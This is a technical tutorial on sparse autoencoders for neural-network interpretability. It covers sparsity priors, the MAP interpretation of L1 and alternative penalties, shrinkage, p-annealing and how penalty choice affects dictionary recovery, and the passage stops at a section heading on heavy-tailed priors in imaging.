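# Choosing sparsity priors and inference methods for sparse autoencoders

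## What a sparse autoencoder estimates

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It approximates each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use sparse autoencoders because many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. In text-retrieval models, for example, *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found one direction that responds to the word "bridge" and another that responds to words about archaeology and the ancient world.

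A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers for each token. A vision model does the same for each patch of an image. These vectors are the internal states, and each one is called an activation. Below, $x$ is an activation and $d$ is the number of its entries.

### More features than dimensions

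A single entry of an activation tends to respond to several unrelated things, so reading activations entry by entry works badly. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues put forward in 2022. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and uses more features than the space has dimensions. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, since a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. But *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that exponentially many directions fit if they can deviate slightly from right angles.

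The price is interference. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, with length 1. Projecting the activation onto $d_i$ returns

$$d_i^\top x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, d_i^\top d_j ,$$

which is the wanted strength plus a leak from every other active feature. If five other features are active at strength 1 and no two directions have an inner product above 0.05 in size, the leak is at most 0.25. With 500 active features it could reach 25 and drown the signal. So superposition is only workable if few features are active at any one time, and sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that this is so.

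In symbols, the assumption is a linear model,

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, a $d \times m$ matrix with $m > d$, whose columns are called atoms. The code $z$ holds one coefficient per atom, most of them zero. The noise $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum leaves unexplained. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state the conditions formally. The dictionary has far more atoms than dimensions, the atoms have unit length and inner products near zero with one another, and each code has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, with $k$ far below $m$.

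If there are more atoms than dimensions and the atoms span the space, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation. Sparsity makes it possible to recover the right one. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees recovery (under conditions on $D$) when $d$ exceeds some constant times $k\log(m/k)$. Clavié and colleagues used 16 active coefficients out of 32,768, which makes $k\log(m/k)$ about 122. If the constant is small, the required $d$ is well within the width of ordinary models. But the guarantee assumes that $D$ is known, and nobody knows the dictionary of a language model, so the sparse autoencoder has to estimate both the atoms and the codes from the activations alone.

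### From a prior to a penalty

Neuroscience faced the same estimation problem thirty years ago. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to small oriented edges. They proposed that the cells form a sparse code for natural scenes, and they searched for such a code by minimising a cost with two terms:

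$$\min_D \Big\langle \min_z \ \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z) \Big\rangle .$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to $x$. The penalty $R(z)$ is larger for codes that spread their activity over many coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. The angle brackets denote an average over the data. The minimisations are nested. For each image, the algorithm first finds the best code with the atoms held fixed, then moves the atoms a little to reduce the remaining error.

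Olshausen and Field ran this on 16-by-16-pixel patches with 192 atoms. The learned atoms were localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of the cells. They tried three penalties, the sums over coefficients of $|z_i|$, $\log(1+z_i^2)$ and $-e^{-z_i^2}$, and reported qualitatively similar results with all three. When they built artificial images from known sparse components, the algorithm recovered those components. A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they concentrated on dictionaries with more atoms than the data have effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. Because such atoms overlap, the best code is no longer a linear function of the input.

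Where does the penalty come from? Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, gave the probabilistic reading that people still use. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry, and that each coefficient comes independently from a Laplace distribution of scale $b$, which has a sharp peak at zero and an exponential tail on either side:

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-Dz\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad p(z) = \prod_i \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|z_i|/b} .$$

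By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of a code, given the activation, is proportional to the product of the two. Its negative logarithm is

$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i |z_i| + \text{const.}$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ does not move the minimum, and it gives the sparse-coding cost with the L1 penalty $\|z\|_1=\sum_i|z_i|$ and

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{b} .$$

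The code that minimises the loss is therefore the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the code with the highest posterior probability. $\lambda$ should be larger when the activations are noisy or the prior is concentrated on small coefficients.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, then $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the dictionary has a single atom of length 1 and the activation lies at distance 2 along it. The loss for a code $z \ge 0$ is $\tfrac12(2-z)^2 + z$. The loss is 2 both for perfect reconstruction ($z=2$) and for leaving the atom out ($z=0$). The minimum loss is 1.5, at $z=1$, where the posterior density is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high as at either alternative. This estimate is half what a plain projection would give, an underestimation known as shrinkage.

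The value of $\lambda$ depends on how the loss is written. Olshausen wrote the squared error without the factor of one half, which gives $2\sigma^2/b$, or 2 in this example. Most sparse-autoencoder papers do the same, so their $\lambda$ needs halving before it is compared with one from a loss that includes the factor. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022, also divided the L1 term by the number of atoms, so the effective penalty fell as the dictionary grew. One of its authors later called this "pretty silly" because it made good settings harder to find.

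The value of $\lambda$ fixes only the ratio $\sigma^2/b$, so the assumed noise level can't be inferred from a trained sparse autoencoder. For example, $\sigma = 1$ with $b = 1$ also gives $\lambda = 1$ and the same codes, though it describes noisier data and larger coefficients. The prior also does not generate sparse codes in the strict sense, because a Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero. The exact zeros come from maximizing the posterior. Because the penalty has a kink at zero, an atom stays out of the code unless its inner product with the residual exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value.

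Sparse autoencoders usually allow only non-negative coefficients. The Laplace prior then becomes an exponential one, $p(z_i) = \frac1b e^{-z_i/b}$ for $z_i \ge 0$ and zero otherwise. The penalty becomes the sum of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ is still $\sigma^2/b$. A feature that can point both ways along a line now needs two atoms, one for each direction.

### The encoder, the decoder and the length of the atoms

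Finding the MAP code means solving an optimisation problem for every activation, and a training run may involve billions of them. A sparse autoencoder replaces the solver with a single learned function. In its basic form, with the ReLU function that sets negative numbers to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b_d .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which multiplies the latents by its weight matrix, the dictionary, and adds a constant offset $b_d$. Training adjusts all four sets of parameters together by gradient descent on the average of $\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$.

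A sparse autoencoder keeps the nested objective's outer minimisation over $D$. It uses an encoder to replace the inner minimisation, which searches for the best code given an activation and a dictionary. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) writes the sparse autoencoder as the sparse-coding problem with the added constraint that every code must be the encoder's output. Statisticians call this use of an encoder amortised inference, because the computation spent training one function is spread over all its later uses.

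There is a case in which the single pass is exact. If the atoms are perpendicular and of unit length, the best non-negative code is $z_i = \max(d_i^\top x - \lambda,\, 0)$, and a ReLU encoder computes precisely this with $W_e = D^\top$ and every offset equal to $-\lambda$. With overlapping atoms the condition becomes

$$z_i = \max\Big(d_i^\top \big(x - \textstyle\sum_{j\neq i} z_j d_j\big) - \lambda,\ 0\Big),$$

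so each coefficient depends on all the others, and the encoder has no access to them when it computes $z_i$. O'Neill and colleagues call the resulting loss in code quality the amortisation gap. It did not stop the method from working on toy data: Conjecture trained a plain ReLU autoencoder on synthetic activations with twice as many features as dimensions, and over a fairly wide range of $\lambda$ the decoder columns came close to the true directions, "to our slight surprise".

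Conjecture also forced every decoder column to have length 1. Without some such rule, the L1 penalty can be reduced without making the coefficients any sparser. Multiplying all atoms by 10 and dividing all coefficients by 10 leaves the product $Dz$, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged, but cuts the L1 penalty to a tenth. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero while just as many latents remain active. Gradient descent would rescale the atoms and coefficients in this way because doing so lowers the loss. Fixing the atoms at unit length prevents this. It also gives the coefficients a common scale, because $z_i$ is then the distance that the reconstruction moves along atom $i$. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients could not be reduced by rescaling, because rescaling does not change that number.

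Olshausen and Field had used a softer rule, adjusting the length of each atom until all coefficients had equal variance. Olshausen called normalisation "rather ad hoc", and his explanation of why the algorithm needs it also shows the limit of interpreting the algorithm as MAP estimation.

That reading holds for codes given a dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues, who derive a spatial variant of the sparse autoencoder as MAP inference, state their theorem for fixed $D$. Fitting the dictionary is a different problem. Maximum likelihood would choose the $D$ under which the activations are most probable, counting every code that might have produced them:

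$$\max_D \Big\langle \log \int p(x \mid z, D)\, p(z)\, dz \Big\rangle .$$

The integral is intractable for large dictionaries, so sparse coding uses only the maximum of the integrand. Olshausen defended this for small noise, when most of the integral lies near the peak. But the maximum leaves out the peak's width, which also affects the integral. Lengthening the atoms makes the peak taller but narrower, because a small error in a coefficient then changes the reconstruction more. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, approximated the integral by fitting a Gaussian around the peak. This added a term for the volume to their learning rule and made separate rescaling of the atoms unnecessary.

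Because of the same shortcut, the prior cannot be learned from the training loss. Olshausen warned that fitting the scale of the prior in this way may favour flat, uninformative priors, because they allow perfect reconstruction. Lowering $\lambda$ lowers the ordinary sparse-autoencoder loss for any dictionary and any codes, so $\lambda$ has to be chosen using some other measure of quality.

### Penalty, sparsity level and algorithm

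The penalty, the sparsity level and the algorithm that computes the code are three separate parts of a sparse autoencoder's description, though discussions often conflate them. The penalty is the function $R(z)$, which under the MAP reading encodes a belief about coefficient sizes. The sparsity level is the number of latents active on a typical token, which researchers report as L0. The algorithm, such as a ReLU encoder or an iterative solver, turns an activation into a code.

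Each of the three can change without the others. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold under an L1 penalty lowers L0 without changing the form of the penalty. O'Neill and colleagues keep a trained dictionary but replace the encoder with an optimiser at inference time, which changes the algorithm and may change the codes even at the same $\lambda$. Clavié and colleagues present the L1 loss as the general form of the objective, but train with an encoder that keeps a fixed 16 latents per token. This sets the sparsity level directly, and the encoder's selection rule enforces sparsity in place of the L1 term. Comparing such a model with an L1-trained one at an L0 of 80 changes all three at once, so a difference in the results cannot be attributed to any one of them.

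### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

The phrase "heavy-tailed" is also confusing because it is used for two unrelated distributions. One is the distribution of a single coefficient across tokens, which is heavy-tailed if very large values are more common than under an exponential distribution. Olshausen and Field's penalty $\log(1+z_i^2)$ corresponds to a Cauchy prior, which is heavy-tailed in this sense. The Laplace prior is the borderline case because its tail is exactly exponential. Older papers use the term more loosely. Lewicki and Olshausen, for example, describe sparse priors in general as heavy-tailed and then use a Laplace prior.

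The other distribution describes how often each latent fires. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, where the $r$-th most common word appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common. Clavié and colleagues counted how often their sparse autoencoder's latents fired over a large collection of web passages and found an approximately Zipfian pattern. However, a group of latents at the top fired extremely often, and after them frequency fell less steeply with rank than it does for words.

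A heavy tail in how often features fire does not imply a heavy tail in how strongly they fire, or the reverse. Conjecture's toy features had very unequal frequencies, but the strength of an active feature came from a uniform distribution, which has no tail. The two properties also need different remedies. A heavy-tailed prior on each coefficient allows for occasional large values but does not help with a latent that fires a thousand times less often than another. Unequal frequencies conflict with the single scale $b$ that all latents share in the usual prior. Under a Laplace or exponential prior, the average size of a coefficient over all tokens, including zeros, equals $b$. If two latents are equally strong when active, but one fires on one token in ten and the other on one in ten thousand, their averages differ by a factor of a thousand, and no single $b$ fits both. Olshausen suggested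 in 1996 that each coefficient could have its own scale, but cautioned that the usual training objective is a poor guide to what the scales should be.

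## Choosing the penalty on each coefficient

A penalty affects a code in two ways. It determines which coefficients are exactly zero, and it changes the size of the others. A single coefficient is enough to see both effects. Take one atom $d$ of length 1 and let $y = d^\top x$ be its inner product with the activation. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 (y-z)^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

When atoms overlap, $y$ is instead the atom's inner product with the part of the input that the other atoms don't explain. We assume $y \ge 0$ below, since the negative case is symmetric.

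### Soft and hard thresholds

Under the L1 penalty, the derivative of the loss for $z > 0$ is $z - y + \lambda$, which vanishes at $z = y - \lambda$. If $y$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the derivative is positive for every $z > 0$, so the loss only rises as $z$ leaves zero. This gives the rule that a ReLU encoder can compute exactly when the atoms are perpendicular:

$$\hat z = \max(y - \lambda,\ 0).$$

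Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding.

Now let the penalty be a count, which is 1 for any non-zero coefficient and 0 otherwise. The size of a non-zero coefficient no longer matters to the penalty, so the best one is $y$ itself, at a loss of $\lambda$. Leaving the atom out costs $y^2/2$. Comparing the two gives the hard threshold:

$$\hat z = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > \sqrt{2\lambda},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

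The $L_p$ penalties $|z|^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1 lie between L1 and the count. For $p = \tfrac12$, a non-zero minimum must satisfy $y = z + \lambda/(2\sqrt z)$, and its loss must also be lower than $y^2/2$. At $\lambda = 1$ this happens once $y$ passes 1.5, where the estimate jumps from 0 to 1. The Cauchy penalty $\log(1+z^2)$, one of the three that Olshausen and Field tried, leads to a cubic equation,

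$$y = z + \frac{2\lambda z}{1+z^2},$$

which is easy to solve numerically. At $\lambda = 1$ the four rules give:

| $y$ | L1 | $L_p$ with $p=\tfrac12$ | Cauchy | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.26 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.84 | 9.80 | 10 |

One formula accounts for the lower two rows. At any non-zero minimum the derivative of the loss is zero, so

$$y - \hat z = \lambda R'(\hat z).$$

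Shrinkage is $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty at the estimate. L1 has slope 1 everywhere, so it shrinks every active coefficient by the same amount. The Cauchy slope is 0.74 at $z = 2.26$ but only 0.20 at $z = 9.80$, and it keeps falling as $z$ grows. The count is flat away from zero, so it causes no shrinkage. The slope of the penalty is also the rate at which the prior's log density falls, so a prior whose tail decays more slowly than an exponential shrinks large coefficients only a little.

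The top row depends on the penalty's shape near zero, not on its tail. L1 has a kink at zero, and the count has a jump there. The Cauchy penalty is flat at zero, so any positive $y$, however small, produces a positive coefficient. In a sparse autoencoder, the ReLU can still set such a coefficient to zero, but the penalty provides almost no push toward it.

Under L1, a single number sets both the threshold and the shrinkage. In *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012) saw little reason to expect this coupling in realistic data. Rescaling the reconstruction does not undo the shrinkage, because L1 removes a third of the coefficient when $y = 3$ and a tenth when $y = 10$, as the table shows, and no single factor corrects both. Wright and Sharkey (2024) proposed fine-tuning the trained sparse autoencoder without any penalty, so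 that L1 would still choose the latents but the fine-tuning would correct their sizes.

A penalty can also have both a kink at zero and a slow tail. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026), a signal-processing paper, compares two. The log-sum penalty $\log(1 + |z|/\epsilon)$ has slope $1/\epsilon$ at zero and grows logarithmically. With $\lambda = \epsilon = 1$ it gives 0, 2.73 and 9.91 for the three values of $y$ in the table, so it has L1's exact zero and less shrinkage than the Cauchy penalty. Some bias remains because the penalty never stops growing. The minimax concave penalty does stop:

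$$R(z) = |z| - \frac{z^2}{2\gamma} \ \text{ for } |z| \le \gamma, \qquad R(z) = \frac{\gamma}{2} \ \text{ beyond.}$$

For $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the estimate is zero up to $y = 1$, rises as $2(y-1)$ until $y = 2$, and equals $y$ from there on. The rule doesn't shrink large coefficients, and it avoids the jump of hard thresholding.

### The price of a slow tail

The main reason to still use L1 is that it is convex. With the dictionary fixed, every local minimum of the L1 loss is a global minimum, so a solver that goes downhill reaches an optimal code wherever it starts. Penalties with slow tails lose this guarantee, at least for some settings.

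With the Cauchy penalty, the one-coefficient loss can have more than one minimum only when $\lambda$ is large. Its second derivative is never below $1 - \lambda/4$, so it has a single minimum for $\lambda$ up to 4. At $\lambda = 8$ and $y = 8.5$ it has two, at $z = 0.77$ with loss 33.6 and at $z = 5.84$ with loss 32.0. Gradient descent started from zero stops at $z = 0.77$, the minimum with the higher loss.

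With $L_p$ and $p < 1$, the problem occurs at every $\lambda$, because the slope of $|z|^p$ is infinite at zero, which makes zero a local minimum. For $p = \tfrac12$, $\lambda = 1$ and $y = 10$, the objective is 50 when the coefficient is zero and about 3.15 at the best nonzero value, but it rises before it falls as the coefficient moves away from zero. The count penalty also makes zero a local minimum, and it provides no useful gradient anywhere.

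Even when the training problem is convex in the codes, it isn't convex as a whole, because the dictionary and the codes multiply each other. An L1-trained sparse autoencoder can therefore settle in different solutions from different starting points. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect on GPT-2 by training sparse autoencoders with about 64 active latents per token from five random seeds, keeping the data order the same and adding penalties of increasing strength on the size of the coefficients. The score for agreement between the dictionaries was 45.8 with no added penalty and 57.3 with the strongest, although L0 hardly moved (from 64.0 to 63.5) and reconstruction was about as good. So a penalty can change which dictionary training finds even when something else already fixes the number of active latents.

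The same sweep raised a second measure, of how far the seeds share latents, by much more, from 6.4% to 94.9%. The dictionary score is the safer guide to whether the atoms have become more reproducible, because a different architecture reached 65.8% on the second measure with no penalty, while its dictionaries agreed slightly less (44.3).

There is less evidence here for choosing between L1 and its alternatives. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that ReLU sparse autoencoders learned more consistent features across seeds than some versions of TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients. This fits the idea that L1 makes training more stable, but the result could also come from differences in how the two methods compute the code.

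### Starting convex and ending concave

One way to avoid local minima is to start with an L1 penalty and change it gradually. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* and called it p-annealing. They had found that training with a low $p$ from the start tended to get stuck, so they kept $p = 1$ for the first 10,000 steps, then lowered it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training.

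Changing $p$ also changes the scale of the penalty. Consider a code with two active coefficients, 4 and 0.01. At $p = 1$ they contribute 4 and 0.01 to the penalty. At $p = 0.2$ they contribute 1.32 and 0.40. The total has dropped by more than half, and the share of the small coefficient has gone from a quarter of a percent to 23%. That shift is the purpose of the method, because it moves the pressure from large coefficients to weak ones. The drop in the total is an unwanted side effect. To cancel it, Karvonen and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ whenever $p$ changes:

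$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum_i z_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum_i z_i^{\,p_{s+1}}},$$

with both sums taken over several recent batches. In the example, $\lambda$ would rise by a factor of about 2.3 between the two ends of the schedule.

They tested the method on two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models are given only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that they track the board internally. Researchers can therefore list features that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3", which they can't do for ordinary text. For each feature on the list, the authors found the latent that best detects it and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected. They called the average of these scores "coverage".

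Across more than 500 sparse autoencoders per game, p-annealing gave consistently higher coverage than a constant L1 penalty. It roughly matched Gated sparse autoencoders, which estimate the support and the sizes of the coefficients separately and need about 50% more computation per pass, but on chess the Gated autoencoders preserved more of the language model's predictive accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues also measured shrinkage by dividing all reconstructions by a single factor $\gamma$, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the activations. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. P-annealing and Gated autoencoders both reduced shrinkage relative to L1, but typical values of $\gamma$ were near 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so the amount of shrinkage depended heavily on the language model.

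The improvement from p-annealing was small compared with the remaining gap between sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labeled data. The best sparse autoencoder of any type reached a coverage of 0.48 on the chess board and 0.52 on the Othello board, while linear probes scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the same activations.

Some evidence suggests that the trap at zero also matters in practice. In *Aligned Training* (2026), sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents were trained on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. With p-annealing, only about 73% of the latents stayed alive, and the rest were dead, meaning they never fired. Combining p-annealing with the paper's own training method brought the dead share close to zero at every sparsity level and usually improved reconstruction. A concave penalty that holds weak coefficients at zero would produce dead latents,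 but L1 also produces them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Penalties that level off

Another way to avoid shrinkage is to let the penalty saturate. In February 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described such an attempt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They used

$$R(z) = \frac{1}{B}\tanh(Bz), \qquad z \ge 0,$$

which has slope 1 at zero, like L1, and almost none for large coefficients. With $B = 4$, the slope at $z = 1$ is already down to 0.0013.

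The change improved results on the usual measures, with reconstructions at a given L0 preserving more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to latents that fired far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens, and could not get rid of them.

The shape of the tanh penalty may partly explain the dense latents. A latent that fires with strength 10 on every token adds 10 per token to an L1 penalty but at most $1/B$ to the tanh penalty, so the tanh penalty discourages frequent strong firing much less. This is probably not the full explanation, because a larger $\lambda$ should then have removed the dense latents, and Anthropic reported that it didn't.

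Two other experiments from this period show how hard it was to isolate the effect of a penalty. In one, a researcher trained sparse autoencoders on the first layer of GPT-2 small with the penalty $z/(z+\epsilon)$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. This function has a steep kink at zero and levels off at 1. Three of the five models had both a lower L0 and a lower reconstruction error than a public L1 model. The best-balanced one had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower error.

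However, the loss had another new term, which penalised any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Without that term, the new penalty left half or more of the latents dead and did no better than L1. When the researcher kept the term but replaced the new penalty with L1, the error was similar but L0 was about twice as high. This last comparison is the most informative, and suggests that the saturating penalty did help once the other term kept the latents alive. A few dense latents appeared again. Seven fired on more than 20% of tokens, several apparently in response to a token's position in the text.

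The other experiment measured how many of 180 facts about the board at least one latent could detect in OthelloGPT, a language model trained on Othello games. A latent counted as a good detector if its AUROC was above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that the latent fires more strongly on a random positive example than on a random negative one.) Training with an L1 penalty gave good detectors for 29 facts, and training without a penalty gave them for one. Penalizing a smoothed count of nonzero coefficients, with an S-shaped curve in place of the jump at zero, gave them for 38.

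The gain is sizeable, but 38 was the best result from a search over settings, while the L1 run reused a coefficient that had given 33 in earlier work. The codes in the winning model were also barely sparse, with 32.6% of the coefficients exceeding 1. This is probably because the penalty followed an S-shaped curve, which is shallow at both ends. It rose from 0.01 at $z = 0$ to 0.99 at $z = 10$, and its slope was about 25 times smaller at zero than at $z = 5$, so weak coefficients were barely penalized. Smoothing a count this widely removes the property that produces zeros. The author described the results as a search for methods worth studying, not as strong evidence against L1.

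By June 2024, Anthropic's team had concluded that tanh might not have been as bad as they had thought. They compared L1 models with Gated and TopK models and found that dense latents were common among methods that reduce shrinkage. In a blind test on 100 latents, human scores showed no discernible difference between methods. The dense latents seemed harmless at low L0 but were still a concern at high L0. A TopK model with 100 active latents had dozens that fired on more than one token in ten, and most of these made no sense.

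Half a year later, the training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the penalty again, in the form $\tanh(4z)$, together with an activation rule that has its own learned threshold. The recipe multiplies each coefficient by the length of its atom so that rescaling them doesn't reduce the penalty. The suggested weight of 20 becomes $\lambda = 10$ in a loss with half the squared error. At that weight, the one-coefficient calculation gives almost exactly the count rule, because the tanh levels off at about $z = 1$ and a coefficient has to exceed $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ before keeping it lowers the loss. The recipe also raises $\lambda$ from zero to its final value over the whole of training, so this threshold grows as well. Anthropic had not tested the choices separately, so the recipe doesn't show how much the tanh contributes.

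### More recent comparisons

Synthetic data let researchers check the atoms directly against known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 128 atoms on the activations of a toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. It counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Strengthening the L1 penalty 33-fold lowered L0 from 14.7 to 4.4 and raised the share of features recovered from 15% to 77%. TopK at an L0 of about 4 recovered all 22 features with every seed.

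TopK did best, but increasing the L1 penalty from its weakest to its strongest setting added 62 percentage points, while switching from there to TopK added another 23. Someone who compares penalties without fixing L0 could easily mistake the effect of a better sparsity level for the effect of a better penalty. The test problem was also very small, with an average of 1.6 active features per input.

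On real models the advantage over L1 is less uniform. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites an evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues in which plain ReLU models remained competitive with newer activation rules in the semantic quality of their latents. Shrinkage distorts the sizes of coefficients, but a latent can still have the right meaning when its coefficient is distorted.

For some uses, the size matters. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several models from one shared code, with a separate decoder for each model. Researchers use it to find features that only one of the models has, by looking for latents whose decoder vector is close to zero in all the others. The original L1 version multiplies each coefficient by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors, which amounts to an L1 penalty on each model's contribution. Judging by the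 soft threshold, a feature that is strong in one model and weak in another can lose its weak contribution entirely and then look exclusive to the first model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues reporting that L1 creates misleading model-specific latents, and gives this as one reason for using a hard limit on the number of active latents.

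Penalties have also come back into use alongside hard limits. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) added two penalties to TopK models trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. One, an L1 penalty on only the coefficients that TopK is about to discard, left the kept coefficients almost unchanged and improved interpretability more than the other.

The other is the ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean length, $\|z\|_1/\|z\|_2$. Doubling a code doesn't change this ratio, so the penalty doesn't shrink coefficients as L1 does. The ratio measures how evenly the code's magnitude is spread across coefficients, and equals 1 for a single active coefficient and $\sqrt k$ for $k$ equal ones. In the CLIP experiments, the penalty concentrated the code on fewer latents, so reconstruction suffered less when the experimenters kept fewer latents at test time than in training. In the OthelloGPT experiment,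 the squared ratio was the only source of sparsity, and it produced 21 good detectors, fewer than L1 did. The ratio thus seems more useful for reshaping a code that is already sparse than for making a code sparse.

### Penalties and beliefs about the data

So far we have treated a penalty as a rule for turning $y$ into $\hat z$. Under the MAP reading, choosing L1 also means believing that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. How seriously should we take this?

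The MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior, while the posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Rémi Gribonval proved in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (2011) that for any prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior mean, like the MAP estimate, minimises a squared error plus some penalty. The same optimisation problem can therefore give the MAP estimate under one prior and the posterior mean under a different one.

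The two priors can be far apart. Suppose a coefficient is always either $-1$ or $+1$, with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. The posterior mean is then $\tanh(y)$, and it minimises $\tfrac12(y-z)^2 + \phi(z)$ for the penalty with slope

$$\phi'(z) = \operatorname{artanh}(z) - z .$$

This $\phi$ is convex and smallest at $z = 0$, although the coefficients are never zero. Someone who read it as a negative log prior without knowing its origin would wrongly conclude that coefficients are most likely to be near zero.

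L1 cannot arise as a posterior mean under any prior. The posterior mean increases with $y$ unless the coefficient is known in advance, whereas the L1 estimate, the soft threshold, is flat up to $\lambda$. L1 is therefore never quite optimal for minimizing expected squared error in the coefficients. *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* later extended the correspondence between posterior means and penalties from denoising to general linear problems, which include $x = Dz + \varepsilon$ when $D$ is known.

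One can also take the Laplace prior at its word and ask what kind of codes it would generate. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, did this. They call a distribution compressible if a long vector of independent draws from it is nearly sparse, meaning that a small fraction of its entries holds most of its length. For the Laplace distribution, keeping the largest fraction $\kappa$ of the entries and setting the others to zero leaves a relative squared error of

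$$G(\kappa) = 1 - \kappa\Big(1 + \ln\tfrac1\kappa + \tfrac12\big(\ln\tfrac1\kappa\big)^2\Big).$$

For $\kappa = 0.1$, the error is 0.40. Reducing it to 0.1 requires keeping about a third of all entries. The encoder of Clavié and colleagues keeps 16 of 32,768 coefficients. If the true coefficients were Laplace draws, even the best choice of 16 would miss 98% of the squared length. The exponential prior for non-negative codes gives the same figures, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the entries.

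No sparse method could recover codes like these well. Gribonval and colleagues compared ordinary least squares, which ignores sparsity and returns the code with the smallest L2 norm that fits the data, with an oracle that is given the positions of the $k$ largest coefficients and only has to estimate their values. For a random dictionary with $d = 768$ and 32,768 atoms, their formulas give a relative squared error of 0.977 for least squares and 1.003 for the oracle with $k = 16$. A code of all zeros would give 1. They conclude that Laplace vectors are in some sense the worst case for compressed sensing, and that a Laplace model of the data does not explain the success of L1 there.

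By contrast, in long vectors drawn from a distribution with infinite variance, any fixed fraction of the largest entries holds practically all of the squared length, and L1 minimisation can reconstruct these vectors with arbitrarily small relative error. The Cauchy distribution is one example, so vectors drawn from it are nearly sparse, even though MAP estimation under a Cauchy prior never sets a coefficient exactly to zero. MAP estimation under a Laplace prior does produce exact zeros, but vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution are not even approximately sparse.

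The L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder doesn't require exponentially distributed coefficients, and it would be a poor choice if every latent had them. It does require that few features are active. Compressed sensing's recovery guarantees for truly sparse codes depend on the number of non-zero coefficients, not their sizes, so a histogram of coefficient sizes is weak evidence for or against L1. The histogram is more useful for judging shrinkage. The constant that L1 subtracts hardly matters if active coefficients are all far above $\lambda$, but a feature whose strength is often close to $\lambda$ loses much of its size or drops out of the code.

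## Heavy-tailed priors in deblurring, seismology and medical imaging

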